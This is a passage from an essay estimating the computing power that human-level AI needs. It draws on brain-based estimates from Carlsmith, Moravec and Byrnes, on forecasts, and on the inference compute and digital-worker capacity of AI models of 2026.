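Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because big organisations may not use their advantage to protect anyone. They might fail to coordinate, not try, or find that defending against an attack is much harder than carrying one out. He compares this with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which many clever people and powerful institutions could work to ban. He thinks most of them don't, and a few make matters worse. Whether an AI can create a pandemic also depends mainly on how capable it is, not on whether a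 more capable one exists elsewhere. He thinks one or a few systems as good at science as von Neumann could probably do it.

His answer is strong for pandemics, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. It is weaker where defenders can use their bigger computers directly, for instance to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

The early systems may also be so inefficient that they run only on the largest clusters, which would give governments some time. But Byrnes points out that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on big ones, so a start-up or a university group might well find the decisive method first and make it work on the hardware it has.

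He is right that controlling hardware would be equally hopeless at 10^10 and 10^14 operations per second, but the number of human-level systems that could run would be very different. If each system needs 10^14, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 200 million at once. If each needs 10^10, and memory is not a limit, the same chips could run two trillion, or about 240 for every person alive.

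## Estimates from the human brain: 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second

Most people who estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs start with how much the brain computes, because the brain is the only system that certainly does everything a human mind can do. It contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal one another. A neuron receives signals on its branching dendrites. When the voltage across its outer membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse usually releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, and much of learning seems to consist of changes in these weights.

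### Counting spikes

The main approach in Carlsmith, which he calls the mechanistic method, is to work out what these parts do and count the operations a computer would need to do the same. Most of the count comes from one multiplication:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
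| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Product | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death, which is one reason even their number is uncertain by a factor of ten.

Older estimates often assumed too high a firing rate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several well-known calculations assumed that they do so all the time. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, for example, multiplies up to 100 billion neurons by up to 10,000 connections each and up to 100 spikes per second to get 10^17, then lowers the result to 10^16 because all three figures are maximums. But spikes use energy, and the brain doesn't have enough to sustain that rate. Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex can average only about 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 if every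 assumption errs in favour of more spikes. At 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13, more than the whole body. With one spike per second, the Foresight Institute's multiplication gives at most 10^15.

One operation per spike is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, because a computer can imitate that with a single addition. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar thinks it also matters how the voltage change builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and he allows 40 operations for that and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers both and leaves some margin. Carlsmith doesn't expect learning to add much beyond that. In artificial neural networks, working out how to adjust the weights takes about as much computation as running the network, so learning roughly doubles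 the total. Several of the neuroscientists he consulted also thought that 1 to 100 operations per spike would cover learning.

Of the three factors, operations per spike affects the estimate most, changing it by up to a factor of 100, while each of the others changes it by up to a factor of 10. An even bigger difference comes from how the formula treats idle synapses, since it counts no operations for a synapse until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one operation per synapse per step, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times what they would need at one operation per spike.

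Carlsmith treats the idle synapses as an engineering problem, since a well-designed machine could skip them. Present graphics cards are bad at this because they reach their rated speed by multiplying whole tables of numbers at once, including the zeros. In a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Cannell accepts about 10^14 spikes through synapses per second as the best guess but estimates that a graphics card would need about 10^17 operations per second to process them. The connections are so sparse that a table covering them would have 10^15 entries, mostly zeros, and the card would have to go through it a hundred times per second. Even if everybody agreed about the neuroscience, imitating the brain on a 2023 gaming card could therefore take a thousand times as many operations as the brain's useful work.

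### Scaling up the retina

The functional method avoids most of these questions. It starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, then scales up the computation those machines need to the size of the whole brain.

Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is unusually clear. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain along a million fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there, and the retina handles about ten such images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

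- A million detections take 100 million instructions.
- Ten images per second take a billion instructions per second, or 10^9.
- By Moravec's reckoning the brain is 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

This is his 1998 figure. According to the Foresight Institute, his earlier book on the subject, from 1988, gave 10^13, though Carlsmith lists 10^14 for that book too. The last step, scaling up from the retina to the brain, could account for the difference, because the result depends on how size is measured. The brain has only about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10^12. A ratio of 10,000, halfway between the neuron and volume ratios on a logarithmic scale, gives 10^13. The volume ratio is also doubtful. Moravec gives the retina an area of less than one square centimetre, but the actual area is about eleven.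 With his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain is then only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to 3×10^12.

Moravec checked his result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3×10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to a problem as strange as chess. This is weak support, because the fraction depends on how good chess programs are. In 2009 a phone with less than 10^10 operations per second played at grandmaster strength, and the same argument would imply that grandmasters use less than a ten-thousandth of their brainpower.

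Moravec also assumed that programs would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without imitating each neuron. His figure allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he says is probably too few to simulate a real one.

Others have applied the method to other parts of the brain. Kurzweil used a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 10^15. The engineer Eric Drexler compared deep-learning systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating with the parts of the brain that do similar work. According to AI Impacts, he concluded that 10^15 operations per second exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

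In all these calculations, it is hard to decide when a machine does the same job. Moravec's edge detectors do roughly what the retina does, but neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need far more computation. Among the more computationally demanding networks Carlsmith mentions, the least demanding need about 10^7 operations per second for each cell. If each of the million output cells needed its own network, the retina alone would take 10^13 operations per second, and the brain, at Moravec's ratio, would take 10^18. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight. He also gives little weight to the functional method in general, partly because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

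AI Impacts has also estimated the brain's computing power from its internal communication. It estimated that signals cross connections in the brain 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 times per second, and found that eight supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 operations for each such crossing. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10^16 to 3×10^17 operations per second. Nobody has shown that it does, and the ratio may differ because supercomputer designers choose theirs to suit physics simulations, while a synapse stores, moves and processes information in one place.

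### Enough, and perhaps far more than enough

After interviewing more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does, and that there is a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He was trained in philosophy rather than neuroscience, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. His two figures correspond to about one H100 and about a million H100s. A million is a twentieth of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, so even his pessimistic case would be a large but possible project.

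Both figures are estimates of how much computing power is enough, which is the point of his comparison with the old bridge. He also gives a more direct reason to think that counting parts can give too high an estimate. Suppose somebody who didn't understand computers tried the mechanistic method on an Nvidia V100, a 2017 data-centre chip. It has about 2×10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times per second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick would give 2×10^19 operations per second, but the chip performs about 10^14. The estimate would be 200,000 times too high because a single multiplication uses many transistors.

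Something similar could be true of neurons. In recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the network's activity. Part of the reason may be that single neurons are noisy, so the brain uses many of them to represent one quantity. A computer's arithmetic is practically free of noise, so it could store that quantity once. Carlsmith regretted not having time to look into this further, since it could greatly lower the estimate.

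The overshoot may be small for some tasks, however. Christiano told him that he expected the brain's methods to be close to optimal for at least some of the tasks that use most of its resources. This fits with his view that a crow-sized mind might do science well, since science may not be one of those tasks. A machine that has to match people at everything, though, must also match them at the tasks brains do best.

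Counting parts can also give too low an estimate if the count leaves out something essential. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers didn't know enough about what the neurons and their connections do, which was a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power.

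### The pocket calculator

Byrnes uses the same formula in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and picks the low end for nearly every input. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, because the neurons with many thousands of synapses are mostly pyramidal cells in the cortex, and other types have fewer. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. He is comfortable with one operation per spike, and cites a paper that explains some complicated behaviour of dendrites as "just some ANDs and ORs", which take a chip much less computation than a floating-point operation. These figures give 10^13 operations per second, and he allows up to 10^14.

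He then argues that even this is too much. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which takes its processor a few clock cycles. It can also multiply them by simulating a pocket calculator, keeping track of how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another. Both methods produce the right answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. He argues that simulating neurons in order to think is like simulating the calculator, and that a programmer who understood what the neurons were computing could write a program to compute it directly.

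Hobbyists have tried this with a real chip, simulating every transistor of a 6502, a close relative of the Commodore 64's processor. Their computer's clock was about a thousand times faster than the 6502's, but the simulation ran a thousand times slower than the original, a roughly millionfold loss. The factor of 100 that Byrnes suggests for the brain looks modest by comparison.

People can skip simulating a calculator because they know what multiplication is, but nobody has a comparable description of what the cortex does. The tools of neuroscience may not be enough to find one. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate everything, and still couldn't work out how it processes information. Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 therefore applies only if somebody has understood the brain's method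 or found one as good. He says that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers miss an important principle that the brain uses, make up for it with brute force, and don't find it for years.

### How much does a brain store?

The same disagreement about what to count affects memory estimates. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, which makes 100 terabytes. Byrnes began with 10 gigabytes, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Besides comparing the brain with language models, he calculates that a person would accumulate 10 gigabytes by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which already seems high to him. He adds that if the rest of Moravec's 100 terabytes held sights, sounds and movements, it would be odd that programs for recognising speech, labelling images and controlling robots each compress to less than a gigabyte.

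The brain may use 100 trillion synapses to store so little information because it has to store much of it repeatedly. Each small patch of the visual cortex handles its own part of the visual field and probably has to learn separately what an edge looks like. An artificial network can learn this once and use the same weights everywhere. More generally, a synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

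One commenter objected that the comparison with language models assumes what it is supposed to prove, namely that a 2022 model already holds all the information human-level language requires. Byrnes asked in reply what additional information would be needed. That is a fair question, but being unable to answer it doesn't show that no more information is needed.

In June 2024 he published two corrections. The first was the increase to 100 gigabytes, to account for people with exceptional memories. The second, which may matter more, was that he had confused the amount of information a brain has stored with the amount it has room for. He now thinks the spare room is important for learning. A brain may keep track of a vast number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why engineers get better results by training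 a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

Byrnes believes that a real AGI must keep learning, so it might need that room as well. He guesses that the spare ideas matter for fewer than 1% of the spikes, and that the machine could use a compact version of its beliefs the rest of the time. If he is wrong and an AGI needs 10 to 100 terabytes, a possibility he lists among his doubts, it would fill the memory of roughly 400 to 4,000 gaming cards, however few operations it performed.

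### Is one neuron a whole network?

So far we have assumed that a neuron only adds up its inputs and fires if the total is large enough. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues tested this on a detailed computer model of a single pyramidal cell. They fed it random inputs and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded. When the researchers removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026), which compares neurons with the elements of quantum computers, cites the result with five hidden layers.

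Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2×10^10 operations per second. The table compares it with simpler models, each multiplied by 10^11 neurons.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | For the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13,000 | 10^15 |
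| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the flow of ions, treating the cell as a single point | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 |

The first three rows span the same range as the spike count, even though the brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, because the neuron models run at every time step while the synapses require computation only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith thinks that the classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations are already more than is needed, and that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

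There are several objections to the last row. Beniaguev and his colleagues expected that a smaller network would be enough, and they released their data so that others could look for one. They were also trying to predict individual spikes very precisely, which the brain may not need to do. Most importantly, a system can be hard to predict without doing anything useful. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do a supercomputer's work. The researchers proposed a good way to test whether the neuron's complexity is useful, by trying to teach a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Christiano is very sceptical that it could learn to do so.

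The dendrites are the most likely place for extra computation. They can produce their own spikes, and one study of living animals found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body. Spikes use scarce energy, so these presumably serve some function. Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's report and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested a limit on how much computation dendrites could add. A plain neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and, say, 10 operations to decide whether to fire, or 1,010 in all. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up its 100 inputs and makes its own 10-operation decision, and the cell body then adds the ten results and makes a final decision. The total is 1,120 operations, only 11% more. Because dendrites form a tree, they can't have more branching points than inputs, so even in the extreme case the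 number of operations rises only about elevenfold.

This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a model of the plain neuron already performs an operation for every input at every time step. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike per second, an average of only one spike arrives per millisecond, and the estimate based on counting spikes allows one operation for it. If the model also had to compute the output of each of a hundred dendritic branches every millisecond, it could need a hundred times as many operations or more. A programmer might avoid this by letting inputs build up over several steps before computing what the cell does, as Christiano suggests for firing decisions in general. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when neurons fire.

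Recent work offers support for both more complex and simpler models of the neuron. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* cites a finding by Aizenbud and colleagues that a single neuron can solve the XOR problem, which requires responding to either of two inputs but not to both. A single ordinary artificial neuron can't do this, but three together can, so the result is evidence that a biological neuron is somewhat more capable than an artificial one, not that simulating it takes 10^10 operations per second. The same paper says that researchers can still usefully treat neurons as simple on-off units, because the brain relies on populations of them to represent complex things and suppress errors.

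Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, offers the best evidence that neurons are computationally simple. Across several brain regions and species, he found that models in which each input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs explain most of the variability in when neurons fire. These models are equivalent to a standard type of artificial neuron. His result doesn't necessarily contradict Beniaguev's, because Beniaguev's team used random inputs while Lynn studied activity in real brains, where a cell capable of complicated responses may seldom produce them.

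A model that explains "most of the variability" can still miss something important. Stephen Baccus, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, said that the usual measures of fit ignore what a signal means, and gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. If combinations of inputs matter only at rare moments, those moments may be the important ones. Even so, Lynn studied real cells, while the seven-layer network is one striking result about a simulated cell. Lynn's findings make it more likely that the answer is in the upper rows of the table than in the last.

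### Slow chemistry

Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread well beyond a single synapse. These chemicals can change how a whole circuit behaves and how its synapses learn, but their slowness suggests that simulating them doesn't take many operations. Neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, can take minutes to disperse and act on populations of cells at once. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Processing every such release would take few operations compared with processing 10^14 spikes through synapses per second.

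The chemical reactions inside neurons are harder to dismiss. The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla has suggested that each neuron performs about a million chemical "computations" per second. If simulating each one took one operation, the whole brain would need 10^17 operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. Eve Marder, who has spent decades studying a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, told Carlsmith that slow and fast processes in the nervous system interact, and that the usual division between them is partly a matter of experimental convenience. If a faithful model had to update all the slow variables as often as the fast ones, it could need far more computing power.

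The brain's other cells, the glia, probably don't change the estimate much. There are about as many of them as neurons, so if each needed as much computation as a neuron, the total would roughly double. They may add less than that, since by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

People who do count the chemistry or the dendrites in full get much larger numbers. The philosopher Paul Thagard treated the proteins in neurons as processors and arrived at 10^21 calculations per second. Jack Tuszynski got 10^21 from microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give cells their shape. Dettmers, the AI researcher who doubts that AGI is physically feasible, got about 10^21 in 2015 by including possible computation in dendrites. The three counted different things, so their agreement is weaker support for 10^21 than it seems. If all of them were right, the total would be higher.

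### What forecasters make of it

Metaculus forecasts are spread much more widely than Carlsmith's range. In the autumn of 2024 the median was 1.6×10^17, just above the top of that range, with a quarter of the probability below 6.8×10^14 and a quarter above 4.3×10^19. The forecasters gave a 7.3% chance to values below 10^12 and a 4.9% chance to values above 10^26.

Newer forecasts are slightly lower. In November 2024 or soon afterwards, the Metaculus median was 1.1×10^17, with quartiles of 3.6×10^14 and 3.1×10^19, and the probabilities at the two ends were 7.3% and 4.7%. The latest median, 9.9×10^16, is about a third of what it was when Byrnes wrote in early 2023. This drop of half an order of magnitude came over years in which AI changed enormously, and it is small compared with the five orders between the quartiles. Few people may bother to revise a forecast on a question that could stay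 open until 2075.

The forecasters consider high requirements more likely than Carlsmith does. They gave a 25% chance that the requirement is above 4.3×10^19 operations per second, while he gave less than a 10% chance that it is above 10^21. Byrnes read the comments under the question and found only one specific argument for such high numbers. Aguirre, who wrote the question, had based it on the minimum energy that computation physically requires.

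Part of the top end may come from forecasters who had a detailed brain simulation in mind, which the question accepts as an answer. But on a separate question, Metaculus gives only a 1% chance that brain emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. So most of the 4.9% above 10^26 must come from forecasters who think that even an AI that doesn't copy the brain could need that much computing power, or who didn't want to rule anything out.

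## What it takes to run the AI models of 2026

Estimates based on the brain depend on guesses about what neurons compute. Language models are easier to measure, because their designers know which operations they perform and some companies publish the numbers. The best models of 2026 also do a good deal of expert work, so we can use the computing power they need to run as a measure of how much that work takes with existing methods.

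### Two operations per parameter

A language model represents the text it is working on as lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains large tables of parameters. The model multiplies the numbers in a list by the parameters in a table and adds up the products, so each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. A mixture-of-experts model skips the experts it isn't using, so only the active parameters count:

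operations per second ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

A model with 10^11 active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second needs 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s. That is about an eighth of an RTX 4090's rated speed and a hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which each layer compares the new token with earlier ones to find those that matter. These comparisons use no parameters of their own, but their number grows with the length of the text. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each working with lists of 12,288 numbers. Comparing a token with one earlier token and then blending in that token's contents takes about 4 × 12,288 operations per layer, or 4.7 million across all layers. At GPT-3's maximum length of 2,048 tokens, this adds about 3% to the 3.5×10^11 operations the rule gives. At a million tokens, it would add 4.7×10^12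 operations, about thirteen times the rule's figure.

Newer models can read a million tokens because their designers found kinds of attention that take less computation and memory. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at that length DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model of 2026, uses 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the memory to keep track of earlier text.

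The rule also leaves out the time chips spend idle. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, assumes that chips running language models run at only 5% to 30% of their rated speed. A copy that performs 10^13 useful operations per second would need hardware rated at 3×10^13 to 2×10^14 operations per second.

### Published sizes and estimated ones

The 10^11 active parameters in the example are very close to the number in Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 104 billion, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. DeepSeek publishes the sizes of its two V4 models, and DemandSphere (2026), a company that tracks AI models, lists those of Mistral Large 4, a French model from October. The last column is based on an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second for each model.

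| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1×10^11 | 1.0×10^13 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 1.0×10^11 | 5.2×10^12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8×10^10 | 4.9×10^12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 285 billion | 13 billion | 2.6×10^10 | 1.3×10^12 |

Real speeds vary, but the computing power needed stays close to 10^13 FLOP/s. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as the slowest model in its comparison, at 32.9 tokens per second, which works out at 7×10^12 FLOP/s. NVIDIA says one of its server racks can run DeepSeek-V4-Pro at more than 150 tokens per second for each user, which takes about 1.5×10^13 FLOP/s.

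One gaming card can perform enough operations per second to run any of the four models, but memory is the obstacle. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 58 gaming cards. A single card with enough memory would still be slow, because it would have to fetch 52 gigabytes of active parameters for every token. At 10^12 bytes per second, it could generate only about 19 tokens per second, although its arithmetic units could handle 400. Data centres avoid this limit by serving many users at once. Cannell's objection to the gaming PC therefore holds for these models, though it may not hold for a future AGI.

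OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. At 50 tokens per second, it would need between 5×10^12 and 3×10^13 FLOP/s.

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a model's number of parameters from how much factual knowledge it stores. A model can compute the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store the year an obscure museum opened. Earlier research suggests that models can store only about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and tested 93 open models of known size to measure how the score rises with the number of parameters. He then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models. By these estimates,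 several plausibly have more than 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the largest open model he tested.

His estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and they are for total parameters, which predict a model's knowledge better than active parameters do. To estimate the computing power needed to run a model, one has to guess how many parameters are active. If a closed model had 10 trillion parameters and activated the same share of them as Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 300 to 370 billion would be active, and it would need 3 to 4×10^13 FLOP/s.

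Training compute sets a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to run a model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on at least 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training with 10^26 FLOP therefore allows at most about 900 billion active parameters. Running a model of that size at 50 tokens per second takes about 9×10^13 FLOP/s. The most capable Claude models may be exceptions. In the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about this figure, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable having used more.

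### What the models do at this rate

By late 2026, models of this kind often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some projects are much bigger. Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), describes how Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days under one engineer's supervision.

AI has also proved famous open conjectures. In November 2026, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the speedup quantum computers can achieve on a broad class of problems. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, a report in The Quantum Insider that month, the company's system used an Anthropic model that is not public and found the proof on the third day of a run.

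The size of that model is unknown, so the rule can't give the computing power used for the proof. But it was certainly far below 10^22 operations per second, because no start-up could rent enough chips to reach that rate. Even at their full rated speed on 8-bit numbers, it would have taken at least a quarter of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

### Long reasoning and a thousand copies

These systems often reason for a long time before they answer. This increases the total number of operations, but the rate for one copy stays about the same, apart from the extra attention computation that a longer text needs. Kimi K3, for example, generated about 130 million tokens to complete one set of tests, roughly twice as many as a typical model. At its measured speed, a single copy would take 46 days to generate that many and would perform about 2.7×10^19 operations in total, at a rate of only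 7×10^12 FLOP/s.

Using more copies does raise the rate. A thousand copies at 10^13 FLOP/s each need 10^16 FLOP/s in total, which is the midpoint of the scale. An H100 is rated at 2×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so if the chips achieve 5% to 30% of that speed, the copies need 17 to 100 H100s. The lower end is about the minimum however many copies run, because storing Kimi K3 alone takes 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. All the copies can share one set of parameters, but each needs additional memory for its own text.

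If the thousand copies ran for three days, as long as the search for the Aaronson–Ambainis proof took, they would write 13 billion tokens and perform 2.6×10^21 operations. Kimi K3's tests cost $2,437, or about $19 per million tokens written. At that price, the run would cost roughly $240,000. That is a lot for one person, but many university departments could pay that for an important problem.

One copy would need more than eight years to write as much. The thousand copies save that time only if they can divide the work, which is easier when they are trying different approaches to a proof than when each step depends on the last. Even if it always took a thousand copies to match one expert, and each copy had ten times as many active parameters as Kimi K3, the requirement would be 10^17 operations per second, a hundred-thousandth of 10^22.

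### How many workers could the chips run?

A model that writes 50 tokens per second may not be working at human speed. One of Epoch AI's two comparisons is based on how fast people think, which is around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, a worker is equivalent to a model running at about 8 tokens per second.

The other comparison uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so it would have to write 28 to 280 tokens per second to keep up. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's size, writing at that rate takes between 3×10^12 and 1.7×10^14 FLOP/s. This is probably the most useful figure to compare with the brain, because the model and the person do the same work at the same speed. The whole range is below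 10^15, but it applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Epoch AI used these comparisons to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI's chips could run:

- OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models in late 2025. After allowing for idle time, they could perform around 10^25 operations per day.
- That was enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and the median of the two methods was 19 trillion.
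- At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, this makes about 80 million workers. At the 800,000 to 8 million tokens implied by the METR tasks, it makes between 2.4 and 24 million.

The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from how to convert tokens into work. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but it may need far more to find a bug.

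If each worker instead needed 10^15 operations per second, as in the brain estimate, the same chips could run only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times fewer than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times higher. Either way, anyone who assumed that an AI worker needs as much computation as a brain would have greatly underestimated what these chips could do on the tasks GPT-5 had mastered.

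*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support* (2026) estimated that the world could support 6.8 million AI workers in March 2026. This is close to Epoch AI's figure, but mostly by coincidence, since Epoch AI's figure is for one company. The paper assumes a 40-hour week, 57.6 million tokens per worker per month (100 per second during working hours) and cloud services that use half their capacity. One of its three methods calculates how many workers the AI companies' revenue of about $90 billion a year would pay for, so it measures demand as well as hardware.

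A newer estimate is much higher, but it includes chips that manufacturers haven't made yet. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to the end of 2027 to estimate how many AI chips the industry could produce, since the supply of this fast memory limits production. They multiplied that number by the number of agents each chip could run. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once with the best models. Agents don't sleep or take weekends off, so they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

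These are hours of running time, not adjusted for how fast or how well the agents work. Li and Bye also warn that delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips unused.

Counting operations alone would have given a higher number. At 5% to 30% of their rated speed, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run 200 million to 1.2 billion copies at 10^13 FLOP/s each. Li and Bye expect fewer copies of the best models, even on a larger stock of chips. The size of those models may explain part of the gap, but memory matters too. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li (2026) argues for a measure that includes memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

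### Does this settle the requirement?

The computing power used to run these models shows that much expert work needs no more than about 10^14 operations per second per worker, and that even large teams of copies need far less than 10^22. But 10^14 may not be enough for everything a person can do, because the same models fail at some things most people find easy.

Many of these failures involve seeing. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly changed version. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on skills such as reading text in pictures and following moving objects, also found consistent weaknesses.

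The models seem to struggle more with understanding pictures than with abstract reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at visual reasoning tasks. Misjudging what was plainly visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, caused 53% of the failures. Another 41% came from wrong conclusions about what the picture only implied, and 5% from errors in abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which suggests a common gap in how developers build or train them.

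It is hard to tell whether closing this gap would take more computing power. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, so letting the models run longer would not close it. But continuous vision would take a lot of computing power with present methods. If a model the size of Kimi K3 turned each picture into 1,000 tokens and processed ten pictures per second, it would need 2×10^15 FLOP/s, about 200 times what it needs to write. A better design could avoid most of that computation by processing only what had changed since the last picture.

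Learning on the job might require even more hardware, mainly for memory. People get better at a new job over months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it has to rely on notes. Adjusting the parameters after every token would only double or triple the operations. But if each copy of a model learned different things and changed all its parameters, the copies could no longer share one set. Each copy of Kimi K3 would then need its own 18 H100s, and 20 million H100s could hold only about a million copies. Developers could avoid much of this by giving each copy a small set of extra parameters to adjust and leaving the rest unchanged. It is unknown whether that would be enough to learn a profession.

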